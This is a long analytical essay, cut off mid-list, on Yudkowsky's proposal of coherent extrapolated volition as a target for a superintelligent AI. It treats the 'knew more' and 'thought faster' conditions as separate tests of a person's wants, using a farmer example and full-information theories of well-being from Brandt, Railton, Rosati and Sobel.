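# The four conditions of coherent extrapolated volition as separate tests of a value

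## The 2004 formula and its four operations

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what people should have a superintelligent AI do, if they can build one and make it pursue a goal they choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed and better in certain other ways the proposal specifies. It would then act on the part of the answer they had in common, rather than carry out their instructions as given or apply a list of moral rules.

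The trouble with simpler goals is what they leave out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines an AI that has learned to make humans smile and ends by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A short list of good principles looks safer, but he thinks it fails for a similar reason. Suppose that what humans care about were a score $U(x)$ on outcomes, the sum of components $U_1(x)$, $U_2(x)$, $U_3(x)$ and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Ten commandments could at best give the AI rough copies of ten components, and it would then act in total disregard of $U_{11}(x)$ through $U_{245}(x)$. (Human minds don't really run on utility functions, as he says himself. The formula only shows the size of the gap.)

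A list also makes its writer's mistakes permanent. Programmers have no special claim to decide for everyone, so Yudkowsky wanted to ask humanity instead. But humanity's present answers also contain mistakes, and CEV is his attempt to consult people without making those mistakes permanent.

### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but a friend who wants to help him knows that the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. The friend could tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, hand him B, quietly move the diamond to A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. It would be odd for the friend to simply hand over box A and think that this had helped Fred.

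Yudkowsky gives several explanations for why it would be odd. Fred would be happier with B. He will predictably wish later that he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because he thought it was that box. He would have chosen B had he known one simple fact. These explanations all agree in the box example, so there is no need to choose between them.

The case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the real Fred by a single belief. In Yudkowsky's harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone consults his volition about the code of a safe AI. Fred would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and would give up many of his people's beliefs. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. But the present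 Fred already has some relevant wishes. Even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

To get from the present Fred to an answer, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. The dynamic takes in a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond, and produces a construal of Fred's volition. Calling a procedure a dynamic does not guarantee that it is a good one. Yudkowsky jokes that one could also imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves. Fred would object to that procedure, so it matters a great deal which changes to Fred the dynamic is allowed to make.

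### The formula and its clauses

Yudkowsky answers with a formula, given "in poetic terms", that defines coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we met four conditions. The formula has four more clauses, and he explains each clause separately.

| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation, in brief | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B | Changes the person |
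| "thought faster" | A further week of thought turns up a simpler way to reach a banana | Changes the person |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | With less hatred in him, Fred would repudiate his wish to kill a man | Changes the person |
| "had grown up farther together" | People develop among other people, not alone in a padded cell | Changes the person |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Where the future turns on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open | Selects among results |
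| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | The AI weighs how strong and how settled wishes are, as well as how many people share them | Selects among results |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only those desires count that the person would want counted | Lets people revise the procedure |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Lets people revise the procedure |

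So half of the formula is about changing a person to see what he or she would then want. The clauses on convergence and coherence determine which of the resulting wants the AI may act on. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused preference of 60%. Coherence does not imply that people will agree. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of CEV takes place, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and keep satisfactory options open elsewhere.

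The sorting is a little rough because "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is close to "were more the people we wished we were". Fred could use either to keep his hatred from governing the outcome. Under the first, the AI leaves his hatred out of the count but doesn't change Fred. The second is an operation on Fred himself, because the AI imagines him as he wishes to be, which shrinks the hatred and may also change every other want that it fed.

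### How far the text supports four separate operations

The best evidence is in the questions and answers at the end of the 2004 essay. A correspondent asked how anyone could extrapolate what people would think if they knew more and thought faster, and whether the AI would collect the wants of current and past humans and extend the trends. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. Ideally, the AI would approximate what would happen if someone upgraded a mind directly: "inserted new knowledge", had the person "sit down and think for a year", and saw what the person's opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years".

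The formula's four operations change a person in different ways. For example, someone could learn a new fact without getting a year to think, or the reverse.

In a later answer in the same list, to the question of why people's extrapolated wishes would ever agree, Yudkowsky traces disagreement to several sources and matches them with clauses of the formula. People guess differently at simple questions of fact, which "knew more" addresses, and they find poor solutions to cognitive problems, which "think faster" addresses. They also have impulses that would matter less in the people they wish they were. This matching, too, only makes sense if each condition has its own function.

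Other signs suggest that Yudkowsky did not have four distinct operations in mind. His reply lists three upgrades, while the formula has four conditions. Fifty years of growing up plausibly covers both a change of character and a shared history, and the reply does not separate them. He "arbitrarily" stretches "think faster" to include thinking smarter, with more neurons if needed. He also combines several changes when he extrapolates Fred's hatred. Fred's wish to be free of hatred deepens over the years, and along the way Fred learns that one of his people's religious beliefs is a myth. Yudkowsky never proposes applying the conditions one at a time and comparing the results. Treating them as four tests of a value is therefore an interpretation. It has decent support for knowledge and reasoning, but weaker support for keeping the other two apart.

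At least one recent paper divides the formula at a compatible point. *Position* (2026), which is about aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws, sets a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for AI systems. It treats "if we knew more, thought faster" as the extrapolation operator itself, and notes that those words already include accuracy and competence. People can check accuracy and competence against the world today, which they can't do with the output of CEV. There is no such obvious outside standard for whether someone has become the person they wished to be.

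### A person in four parts

A simple model makes the interpretation precise. Describe a person by beliefs $B$, a reasoning process $R$, a character $C$ and social surroundings $S$. Character here means temperament, habits and attachments, including any wishes about what sort of person to be. Social surroundings are the people someone lives among and the ideas that pass between them. Between them these produce the person's wants, $W$:

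$$W = f(B, R, C, S)$$

Each operation replaces one of the four inputs to $f$. Knowing more gives $f(B', R, C, S)$, thinking faster gives $f(B, R', C, S)$, becoming more the person one wished to be gives $f(B, R, C', S)$, and growing up farther together gives $f(B, R, C, S')$. A want survives an operation if it is in $W$ both before and after.

The other three parts can't stay fixed, though. Someone who spends a year thinking usefully ends up with new beliefs, so the operation has to change one part directly and let the others change as a result. It is a test of reasoning because no new evidence comes in from outside during that year. It is far from obvious that the four operations remain distinct once these further changes have happened, and the result for someone who undergoes more than one may depend on their order.

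The four operations also differ in the source of the change. New beliefs come from facts about the world. Better reasoning needs only more time or capacity to work on existing material. Social development comes from other people. The direction of a change in character comes from the person, since the standard is who he or she already wishes to be. An AI that made a cruel man kind against all his wishes would not be carrying out this operation.

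In an invented case, a farmer in his sixties wants his daughter to take over the family farm, which his great-grandfather bought. She teaches chemistry in a town two hours away. He says that the farm would give her a secure living, that she belongs there, and that he couldn't bear to see the land sold.

He hasn't seen a serious forecast of what the farm will earn in ten years, and his daughter has never told him whether she wants it, so there is plenty to add to $B$. He has never worked through the alternatives, such as her owning the land and renting it to a neighbour, though he might with a year of thought and no new information. He knows he is controlling and has told his wife he wishes he could leave his children alone, which gives a direction for changing $C$. He has spent his life in a valley where farms go to the children and nobody discusses it. He, his daughter and the neighbours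 could go on living and arguing together for another thirty years, which would change $S$.

If the father's want would vanish as soon as he learned that she would hate the work, then he mostly wanted what was good for her, and the farm was a means to that. If it would survive that news and the year of thought, but fade if he were the less controlling man he wishes he were, then it rested on a trait that he himself disowns. He tells her to come home in both cases, so an AI that looked only at his decision could not tell which kind of want was behind it.

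The farmer's case also separates the accounts that led to the same verdict about Fred's box. Suppose the daughter takes over, hides her unhappiness well, and her father dies content. He got what he asked for, it made him happy, and he never regretted it, but he would not have wanted it if he had known how she felt. The "knew more" condition matches the last of these accounts, and anyone who accepts the condition has to accept that a satisfied man can have been wrong about what he wanted.

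### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky proposed three measures for the result of an extrapolation, whichever operation produced it. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person's present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision is the zero point. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem massively obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, the present self would find the result "blankly incomprehensible", which is different from outrageous. The distance is short if the farmer drops the plan after learning that his daughter has a severe allergy to hay, and medium if it takes him years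 to see that he mainly wanted someone to remember him.

Distance is the amount of explaining it would take to get the present person to accept the result of a change. Each operation is a kind of change that can cover a short or a long distance, so the four can't be ordered from facts as the nearest to shared history as the farthest. Learning one fact can be a short step, but Fred's education in computer science is also a case of knowing more, and it takes him a very long way from where he began.

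Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Yudkowsky's example is someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The outcome may depend on quantum randomness, facts nobody has, or a calculation too long to finish. The farmer's volition has spread if it depends on whether his daughter happens to spend next summer at home.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, a person might not want a banana if he is given it, but complain indignantly that he did want it if it is withheld. A farmer is muddled in the same way if he would resent his daughter for leaving, but would also resent every change she made if she stayed. More facts about the farm may not help him.

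In the 2004 design, these measures limit what the AI may do. Distance and spread weaken a positive instruction much faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's remote future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think the AI should fill present lives with cheesecake. When spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should call a programmer, suspend the problem or shut itself down rather than guess.

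He sets a tighter limit for humans. Someone trying to help a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolation and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises, and calls such exceptions dangerous. A father who tells his grown daughter that she will thank him one day is extrapolating her volition at medium distance, and he has a stake in the answer.

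### What Yudkowsky later kept

Some years later, Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, written for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The article is now also on LessWrong, where it was last edited in August 2023. In this version, the AI does what existing humans would want under three conditions: if they knew everything the AI knew; if they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments; and if they knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. Yudkowsky names knowledge, consideration of arguments, and reflectivity as the "core directions" of extrapolation.

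The later text drops the condition "had grown up farther together". One possible explanation is that Yudkowsky lists the core directions for extrapolation "considered on an individual level", where a social condition would be out of place. That can't be the full explanation, because the three conditions at the start of the text are about existing humans in general and have no social clause either. Part of the dropped condition may now fall under the one about arguments. His example there is a person who wants revenge on a rival family until someone else talks with them at length about what revenge does to civilizations, so it still involves social influence.

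The character clause has also changed, though less visibly. In 2004 the standard was the person one wished to be. The newer standard, reflectivity, is mainly accurate self-knowledge. For example, someone might see a printout of his own emotions, find bitterness where he had assumed goodwill, and change his mind. Self-control is included only "to some degree", with the acknowledgment that this raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which others. The two standards differ in the farmer's case, because a complete record of his motives would show him that he is controlling but leave open whether he wants to stop.

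A companion page on LessWrong treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means. It also lists knowledge, arguments, and self-understanding with self-control, and adds that the arguments must not hack the brain. It places the theory near older ideas in moral philosophy, including ideal advisor theories and the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Goodman, in which people adjust principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Current summaries tend to omit the social condition too. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV as a historical precursor. It describes the improved humans as more intelligent, wise, knowledgeable and reflective, less confused, and with more time to deliberate, but does not mention them growing up together.

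Two days after finishing a draft of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote in it, "This essay is already obsolete!" He had noticed that he was conflating a starting procedure, meant to find out what arrangement people would want next, with a pleasant long-term arrangement for people to live under. He concluded that his rules about coherence and influence (how much agreement the AI needs before it acts) belonged mostly to the long-term arrangement, and he demoted them. He withdrew none of the four conditions, although some accounts say he gave up on CEV at once. He did add that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

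Yudkowsky's restatement calls CEV the "literally optimal or ideal or normative" thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, for people who can trust themselves to aim one perfectly at a very complicated target. He doesn't think they can do that on the first attempt. He would give the first AI a limited task and keep CEV as something a project's members could agree on in advance for the second. By 2023 he was more pessimistic. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that under one well-known bargaining scheme for combining people's wants, 1% of the population could take the entire future by threatening the rest, provided that they sincerely preferred a hell for everyone else. Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways". Cederborg's objection is to how wants are combined across people, so it would hold whatever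 the four conditions did to each person beforehand.

Another of his reasons for caution applies to the conditions themselves. He writes in the restatement that even a term like "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden".

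## Knowing more: how new information changes what people want

A man asks a friend for orange juice, but she finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings him that. Yudkowsky uses a case like this as a very simple example of extrapolated volition. In his variant, there is orange juice, but it is poisonous. In both cases, the friend has to work out what the man would ask for if he knew what she knows.

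Knowing more means correcting false beliefs and filling in missing ones. This tests whether a want depends on a mistake. The test is easiest to apply to instrumental values, which are things people want only as a means to something else. The man wants a pleasant drink and thinks orange juice would be one, so he wants the juice. Terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, are supposed to stay the same when beliefs change.

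In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), a commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky describes how an AI would work out what a person would want if he knew more. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates his terminal values from his beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. A man about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water would get water instead. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be "a highly messy structure", so it's an open question whether anyone's values and beliefs can be separated this neatly.

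### Why free information doesn't hurt, on average

If they do come apart, there is a theorem in favour of knowing more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with fixed goals never lowers his expected utility by looking at free information before he chooses:

$$E\left[\max_{a} E(u \mid a, \text{signal})\right] \;\ge\; \max_{a} E(u \mid a)$$

The right-hand side is the most utility $u$ he can expect if he picks an act $a$ now. The left-hand side is what he can expect if he waits for the signal (whatever he is about to learn) and then picks the act that looks best. The inequality holds because he could ignore the signal and do what he would have done anyway. Averaged over all possible signals, this gives exactly the right-hand side, and picking the best act for each signal is at least as good.

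Suppose the diamond is worth 100 to Fred, an empty box is worth nothing, and he gives box A a 0.6 chance of holding the diamond. Without looking, he asks for box A and expects 60. If he can look inside both boxes first, he expects 100, because he will take whichever box holds the diamond. So looking is worth 40 to him.

Less reliable information helps less. If a friend names the right box 80% of the time, Fred does best to follow her advice, which raises his expectation to 80. A friend who is right 55% of the time doesn't help him, because even after she says B, the diamond is still more likely to be in A, with a probability of about 0.55. He picks A whatever she says and still expects 60. The guarantee also holds only on average. With the more reliable friend, there's a 12% chance that the diamond is in A but she says B, and Fred switches from the right box to the wrong one.

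Fred's choice may change from A to B, but his utility function stays the same, as the proof requires. If looking into the boxes somehow made him stop caring about diamonds, the two sides of the inequality would use different utility functions and could not be meaningfully compared. So if learning a fact changes a terminal value, something other than this kind of updating has happened, and Good's result gives no reason to think the change was an improvement.

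When people say that learning something changed what they care about, there is often a less dramatic explanation. They may have mistaken a means for an end, or wanted something that doesn't exist. Fred, for example, gives up the myth that he could become a celestial being of pure energy, but he still wishes not to hate anyone.

Other cases are hard to classify. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Tasting it might only teach him how to get something he already wanted, namely food he enjoys, or it might create a new desire. Which of these is true matters little for pineapple, but it matters much more for what philosophers call transformative experiences, such as having a child or living a completely different life.

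### Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor

Philosophers had worked on a close relative of this operation for a long time before CEV. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible, to take another of Sobel's examples. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. So a family of theories, going back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, identifies what is good for a person with what he or she would want if fully informed. (Whether a theory that bases value on desire is entitled to improve the desires first is a separate dispute.)

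Richard Brandt's 1979 version specifies a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes it. The person draws on the accepted science of the day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. He repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of this information that would have a specific effect on his desires. Brandt calls this process "value-free reflection" and defines a thing as good if the person would desire it afterwards.

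The repetition is odd from Good's point of view. Fred only needs to learn once that the diamond is in box B. If he has to picture it fifty times before he stops reaching for A, the other forty-nine times give him no further evidence, so any effect they have on him isn't updating. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, makes the related objection that the therapy is a kind of conditioning. It undoes associations that people formed in childhood, so at best it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, without showing which desires are rational. The objection seems right about how the therapy works but a little too harsh about its worth. Someone who knows that the neighbour's dog is harmless but is still terrified of it might reasonably want his fear to match his beliefs, even though this wouldn't correct a false belief.

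Brandt also limits the person to information available at the time. This keeps the theory practical, but a sick man's desire for a poisonous medicine can pass the test if nobody has yet discovered that it is poisonous. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, complained that such a limit makes a person's good "implausibly relativized" to the science of the day. Connie Rosati (1995), one of the main critics of these theories, thought the move from available to full information was a natural response to fairly obvious objections of this kind.

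Full information creates a new difficulty because a fully informed person doesn't need the same things as an ignorant one. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to go to a movie. She would benefit from looking up the session times, but her fully informed self has no desire to, since she already knows them. If people's wants were copied directly from their informed selves, nobody would have a reason to find anything out.

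In 1986 Peter Railton changed the question to avoid this problem. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. The informed self advises the actual self, so the informed moviegoer can tell her actual self to check the times. Likewise, a farmer who knew his daughter's feelings would not need to ask about them, but he could tell the actual farmer to ask.

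Railton's condition also rules out errors of reasoning, so it includes some of what "thought faster" is supposed to add. If a want changes under his test, the test doesn't show whether a new fact or better reasoning changed it.

### Whether the informed self is any guide

Brandt and Railton both ask for vivid knowledge, and Velleman saw a problem in this. The same fact may move people differently depending on whether they take it in as a sentence, a picture or a scene. The farmer could read in a letter that his daughter finds farm work lonely, or he could hear her voice break as she says it. He would learn the same fact either way, but maybe only one of these would change what he wants. If so, there is no single answer to what he would want "given the facts". Someone has to decide how to present them, and an AI that made that choice could partly determine the result.

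One possible reply is to count only the changes that happen no matter how the person learns the fact. That would make the operation more robust, but it would leave many cases undecided, probably including the emotionally important ones.

Rosati criticizes the advisor more directly in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She accepts that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, but argues that full information breaks the connection. Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of her paper gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp fully how this feels for them. If she has no empathy herself, it is unclear why she should be moved by an advisor who does. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary version of him who loves chocolate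 would.

Beaulieu (1997) offers a partial answer in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. He takes Rosati to assume that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations and so leave out her ideals about what sort of person to be. He proposes to treat those ideals as part of her motivations. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, the advisor's empathy is connected to something she cares about. The answer doesn't work for someone who has no such ideal. It also makes the result depend on who the woman wishes she were, which a different condition in Yudkowsky's formula covers.

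Rosati's other argument is that the advisor can't exist. Suppose a person is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin isn't convinced that she has shown such an advisor to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments only work against theories that require full information. She might accept a theory that instead required everything the person is capable of knowing.

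### Sobel's four objections

Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson identify four objections in his paper and apply them to what they call personal CEV, the extrapolated volition of one person.

One problem is called "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, and so would the outlook of their informed self. A farmer's informed self may give different advice at thirty than at sixty-five. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them, and there's no obvious way to weigh their advice against each other.

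Two more objections concern how the advisor could learn what every possible life is like. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He suggests that the most plausible way around this is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process might also drive him insane. Stipulating that he stays sane doesn't help, because anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for that person might go mad.

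Finally, the advisor might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. That could sometimes be right, but Sobel worries that the advisor would decide this because it is used to a far better existence and judges the actual life by how far it falls short. People might take the same view of the lives they would have after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and it wouldn't show that those lives would be bad.

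Muehlhauser and Williamson first note that CEV has a more modest aim than the theories Sobel attacked. Brandt and Railton were trying to say what a person's good is, so their theories need a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is only a method for finding out what someone values with reasonable accuracy. They then propose a parliament, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and appoints some of them to vote and bargain over what to do. The vote deals with the problem of many voices, and no member needs amnesia because each lives only one life.

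They don't claim this solves everything. No member of the parliament can compare all the possible lives, so the members may misjudge some of them. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive him insane, a parliament picked at random would give "a vote by the mad". They also concede that the "better off dead" objection plausibly still holds. Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when people don't accept one as the final answer to those between persons, which seems like a fair question. Cederborg found that in Bostrom's original version, a small group can gain power by threatening everyone else. A few destructive versions of a single person seem able to do the same.

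The comment apparently by Yudkowsky also responds to the better-off-dead objection. It attributes the advisor's contempt to the known human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from where one stands, with losses hurting roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experimenters can use this habit to get people to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the AI would have to replace it with a consistent ranking of outcomes anyway. The advisor would then no longer see the actual person's life as a terrible loss, and would have an accurate enough model of him to know that a modest improvement would make him very happy. This might work, but it removes a way of valuing things that nearly everyone has, so it's hard to describe as just giving people more facts.

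The same comment questions Sobel's assumption that living a life makes someone a better judge of it. If Yudkowsky were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea. He doesn't want this counted as a reason to give him heroin, even though it is true and only the addicted version of him would have felt the craving. He would rather judge possible experiences from outside, by his present values. This seems right for heroin, since almost everyone agrees that the experience corrupts people's judgment. It's much less clear whether a daughter who would come to love farming after ten years of it would have learned something about farming or just adapted to it.

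The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and finds that it depends on an advisor who never makes a mistake. No moral theory could meet that standard, and an advisor who is allowed some errors can also work with incomplete information. One reader of that analysis suggested that if some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither life is better for that person. A theory that gives no verdict in such a case might therefore be correct.

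Sobel has become less pessimistic. According to Ben Bramble's review of his 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel now thinks it may be enough to compare possible futures two at a time, without one person having to grasp them all, or to score each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences of the person living it. Bramble doubts both suggestions. He doesn't see how someone's preferences about her own life could be well informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led.

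Sobel also argues, without relying on amnesia or insanity, that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The farmer may love his valley partly because he has never lived anywhere else. An advisor who had lived in ten thousand valleys would know more about this one than he does, and might be unable to love it.

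How far Rosati's and Sobel's objections apply to CEV depends on how much knowledge "knew more" adds. To find out whether the farmer's want depends on a false belief about the farm's income, an AI only has to correct that belief. It doesn't need a version of him who has lived every life, so most of their objections don't apply. But in Yudkowsky's later wording, people know everything the AI knows, which is about as much as anyone could know, and the objections to that version are much stronger.

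### What happens when researchers tell people facts

Economists and political scientists carry out a small version of this operation on real people. In an information-provision experiment, researchers give a fact to a random subset of respondents, for example half of them, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the subset is random, a difference in answers between the groups is evidence of the fact's effect.

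In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva ran randomized online surveys in the United States, giving some respondents interactive information about income inequality tailored to their own incomes. The information had large effects on how people saw inequality but only slightly moved their preferences about taxes and transfers. Support for the estate tax, however, doubled when the researchers told people how small a share of those who die leave estates that owe it.

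The simplest reading is that opposition to the estate tax often depended on one false belief, that it falls on ordinary families. Support for redistribution in general depends on more than beliefs about inequality. The researchers' partial explanation is that respondents had little trust in government and didn't connect their concern about inequality with the policies meant to reduce it. Someone who is newly worried about inequality but still expects the government to waste the money has no new reason to want higher taxes.

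So a want that persists after someone learns one fact may still be instrumental, because it may depend on other beliefs. The experiment also falls far short of the "knew more" condition, since a few minutes with an online survey can't teach people everything relevant about tax policy. Respondents may not have believed what they read, or may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

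### The farmer learns the facts

The farmer's stated reasons were his daughter's security, her belonging there, and the land. Suppose the farm will lose money within ten years and she would hate the work.

If he learns only about the money, he may still want her to take over, because she belongs there. If he learns only that she would hate it, he may still want it, because she would at least be secure. If he learned both, he might give it up at once. An AI that tested these facts one at a time would find that he still wanted it each time, and might conclude that the want was terminal. To be certain, the AI would have to test the facts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten relevant facts have 1,024 combinations, including the one where he learns nothing.

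Suppose he learns both and still wants her to come home, because of the land. Then he hears that his nephew would love to farm it. If he now stops caring whether his daughter comes back, then he wanted the land to stay in the family, and her return was a means to that. He has lost a want but kept his terminal value, just as Fred can switch boxes without changing his mind about diamonds.

A person may also refuse to consider new information. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. A father who refuses to discuss whether his daughter wants the farm, and who would be bewildered if she left after a year, is in much the same position. The AI can still model what he would want if he knew what she wants, but it is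 harder to say that he would readily agree with the result.

The hardest case is one where he changes his mind about the land itself. Suppose he spends a week with his daughter, watches her teach, and comes home no longer caring who owns the farm. He has learned a lot about her work, but nothing new about the land. He might say he finally understands what matters, while his wife might say he has gone soft. A complete list of the facts he learned that week wouldn't settle which of them is right.

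## Thinking faster: what more reasoning changes

Yudkowsky explained "thought faster" in 2004 with the example of someone who wants a banana and has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get it. With another week of thought, he would see and prefer a simpler way that takes only three ropes and a teddy bear. He would still want the banana, so the extra thought would change only his plan for getting it.

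In Yudkowsky's later, more ambitious version of the condition, people also consider all the arguments. He explains this as considering more of the possible arguments and assessing whether they are valid. A man who did this might stop wanting the banana altogether, perhaps because he decides that he has no right to it. In an intermediate case, he notices that two of his wants conflict and has to give one up.

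"Thought faster" covers three tests of a want. Finding better means tests whether a person wanted something only because he couldn't think of a better way to get something else. Repairing inconsistencies tests whether the want fits with his others. Considering new arguments tests whether he would still want it given reasons he hasn't thought of yet. None of these tests needs new outside evidence, but it's much easier to tell whether a new plan is an improvement than whether a new moral opinion is.

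### Better means to the same end

Suppose the man has thought of a set of plans $A$, and a week of thought adds some more, which gives him a larger set $A'$. If his utility function $u$ stays fixed, then

$$\max_{a \in A'} u(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} u(a)$$

because every old plan is still available. This is a simpler relative of Good's result about free information, and it has the same limit, since both sides have to use the same $u$. It also assumes that he judges the plans correctly. Someone who goes through a thousand plans is more likely to come across one that looks brilliant only because he has missed what is wrong with it, and the teddy bear may not hold the rope. Thinking smarter, which Yudkowsky also allows, should help more with this than merely thinking for longer.

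If the man drops the ropes and sticks as soon as he sees the simple plan, he wanted them only as a means. But he might say he'd rather use them anyway. In that case he was looking forward to building the thing, and getting the banana was only part of his reason for doing it.

Yudkowsky limits "smarter" to straightforward extensions of how the person already thinks. This keeps the result connected to the person, but it doesn't guarantee that the person could understand it.

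### Preferences that go in a circle

Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and who would choose accordingly between any two slices. Experimenters in behavioural economics can produce such circular preferences by picking three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. For example, the eater might prefer onions to pineapple because onions are savoury, pineapple to mushrooms because pineapple is juicy, and mushrooms to onions because onions give him bad breath.

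No utility function fits these choices, because the number it assigns to onions would have to be higher than itself. His circular preferences can also cost him money. If he is willing to pay a penny each time he swaps his slice for one he prefers, someone can lead him from mushrooms to pineapple, from pineapple to onions, and from onions back to mushrooms. He then has the slice he started with and three fewer pennies.

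He can restore consistency by reversing any one of the comparisons:

| Comparison he reverses | His ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |

Each topping comes first in one ranking and last in another. A rule of changing as little as possible doesn't help him choose a ranking, since every repair changes exactly one comparison. He has to change a comparison to be consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which one.

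Yudkowsky thinks this person would still be easy enough to help. A friend could give him the slice he would pick if he saw all three at once, give him the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. With enough brainpower, the friend could also work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences go in a circle. If that answer varied wildly with how the friend explained the problem, Yudkowsky would go back to one of the simpler options.

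All of these seem reasonable, but each relies on something other than consistency to break the tie, such as enjoyment or the man's own choice. Enjoyment can't be the standard in general. Yudkowsky says it would be less helpful to give pepperoni to a vegetarian on the grounds that it would taste best to him.

If a want disappears when someone repairs an inconsistency, that want wasn't necessarily the mistake, because they might have restored consistency just as well by keeping it and dropping another.

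### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

Moral views are harder to repair than pizza preferences, partly because people have general principles as well as opinions about particular cases. The standard method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality, so the judgments needn't be about particular cases.

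Philosophers had mostly described this process in metaphors, and critics wondered whether there was anything definite behind them. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a formal model that a computer can run. The inputs are:

- a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, including the negation of each one;
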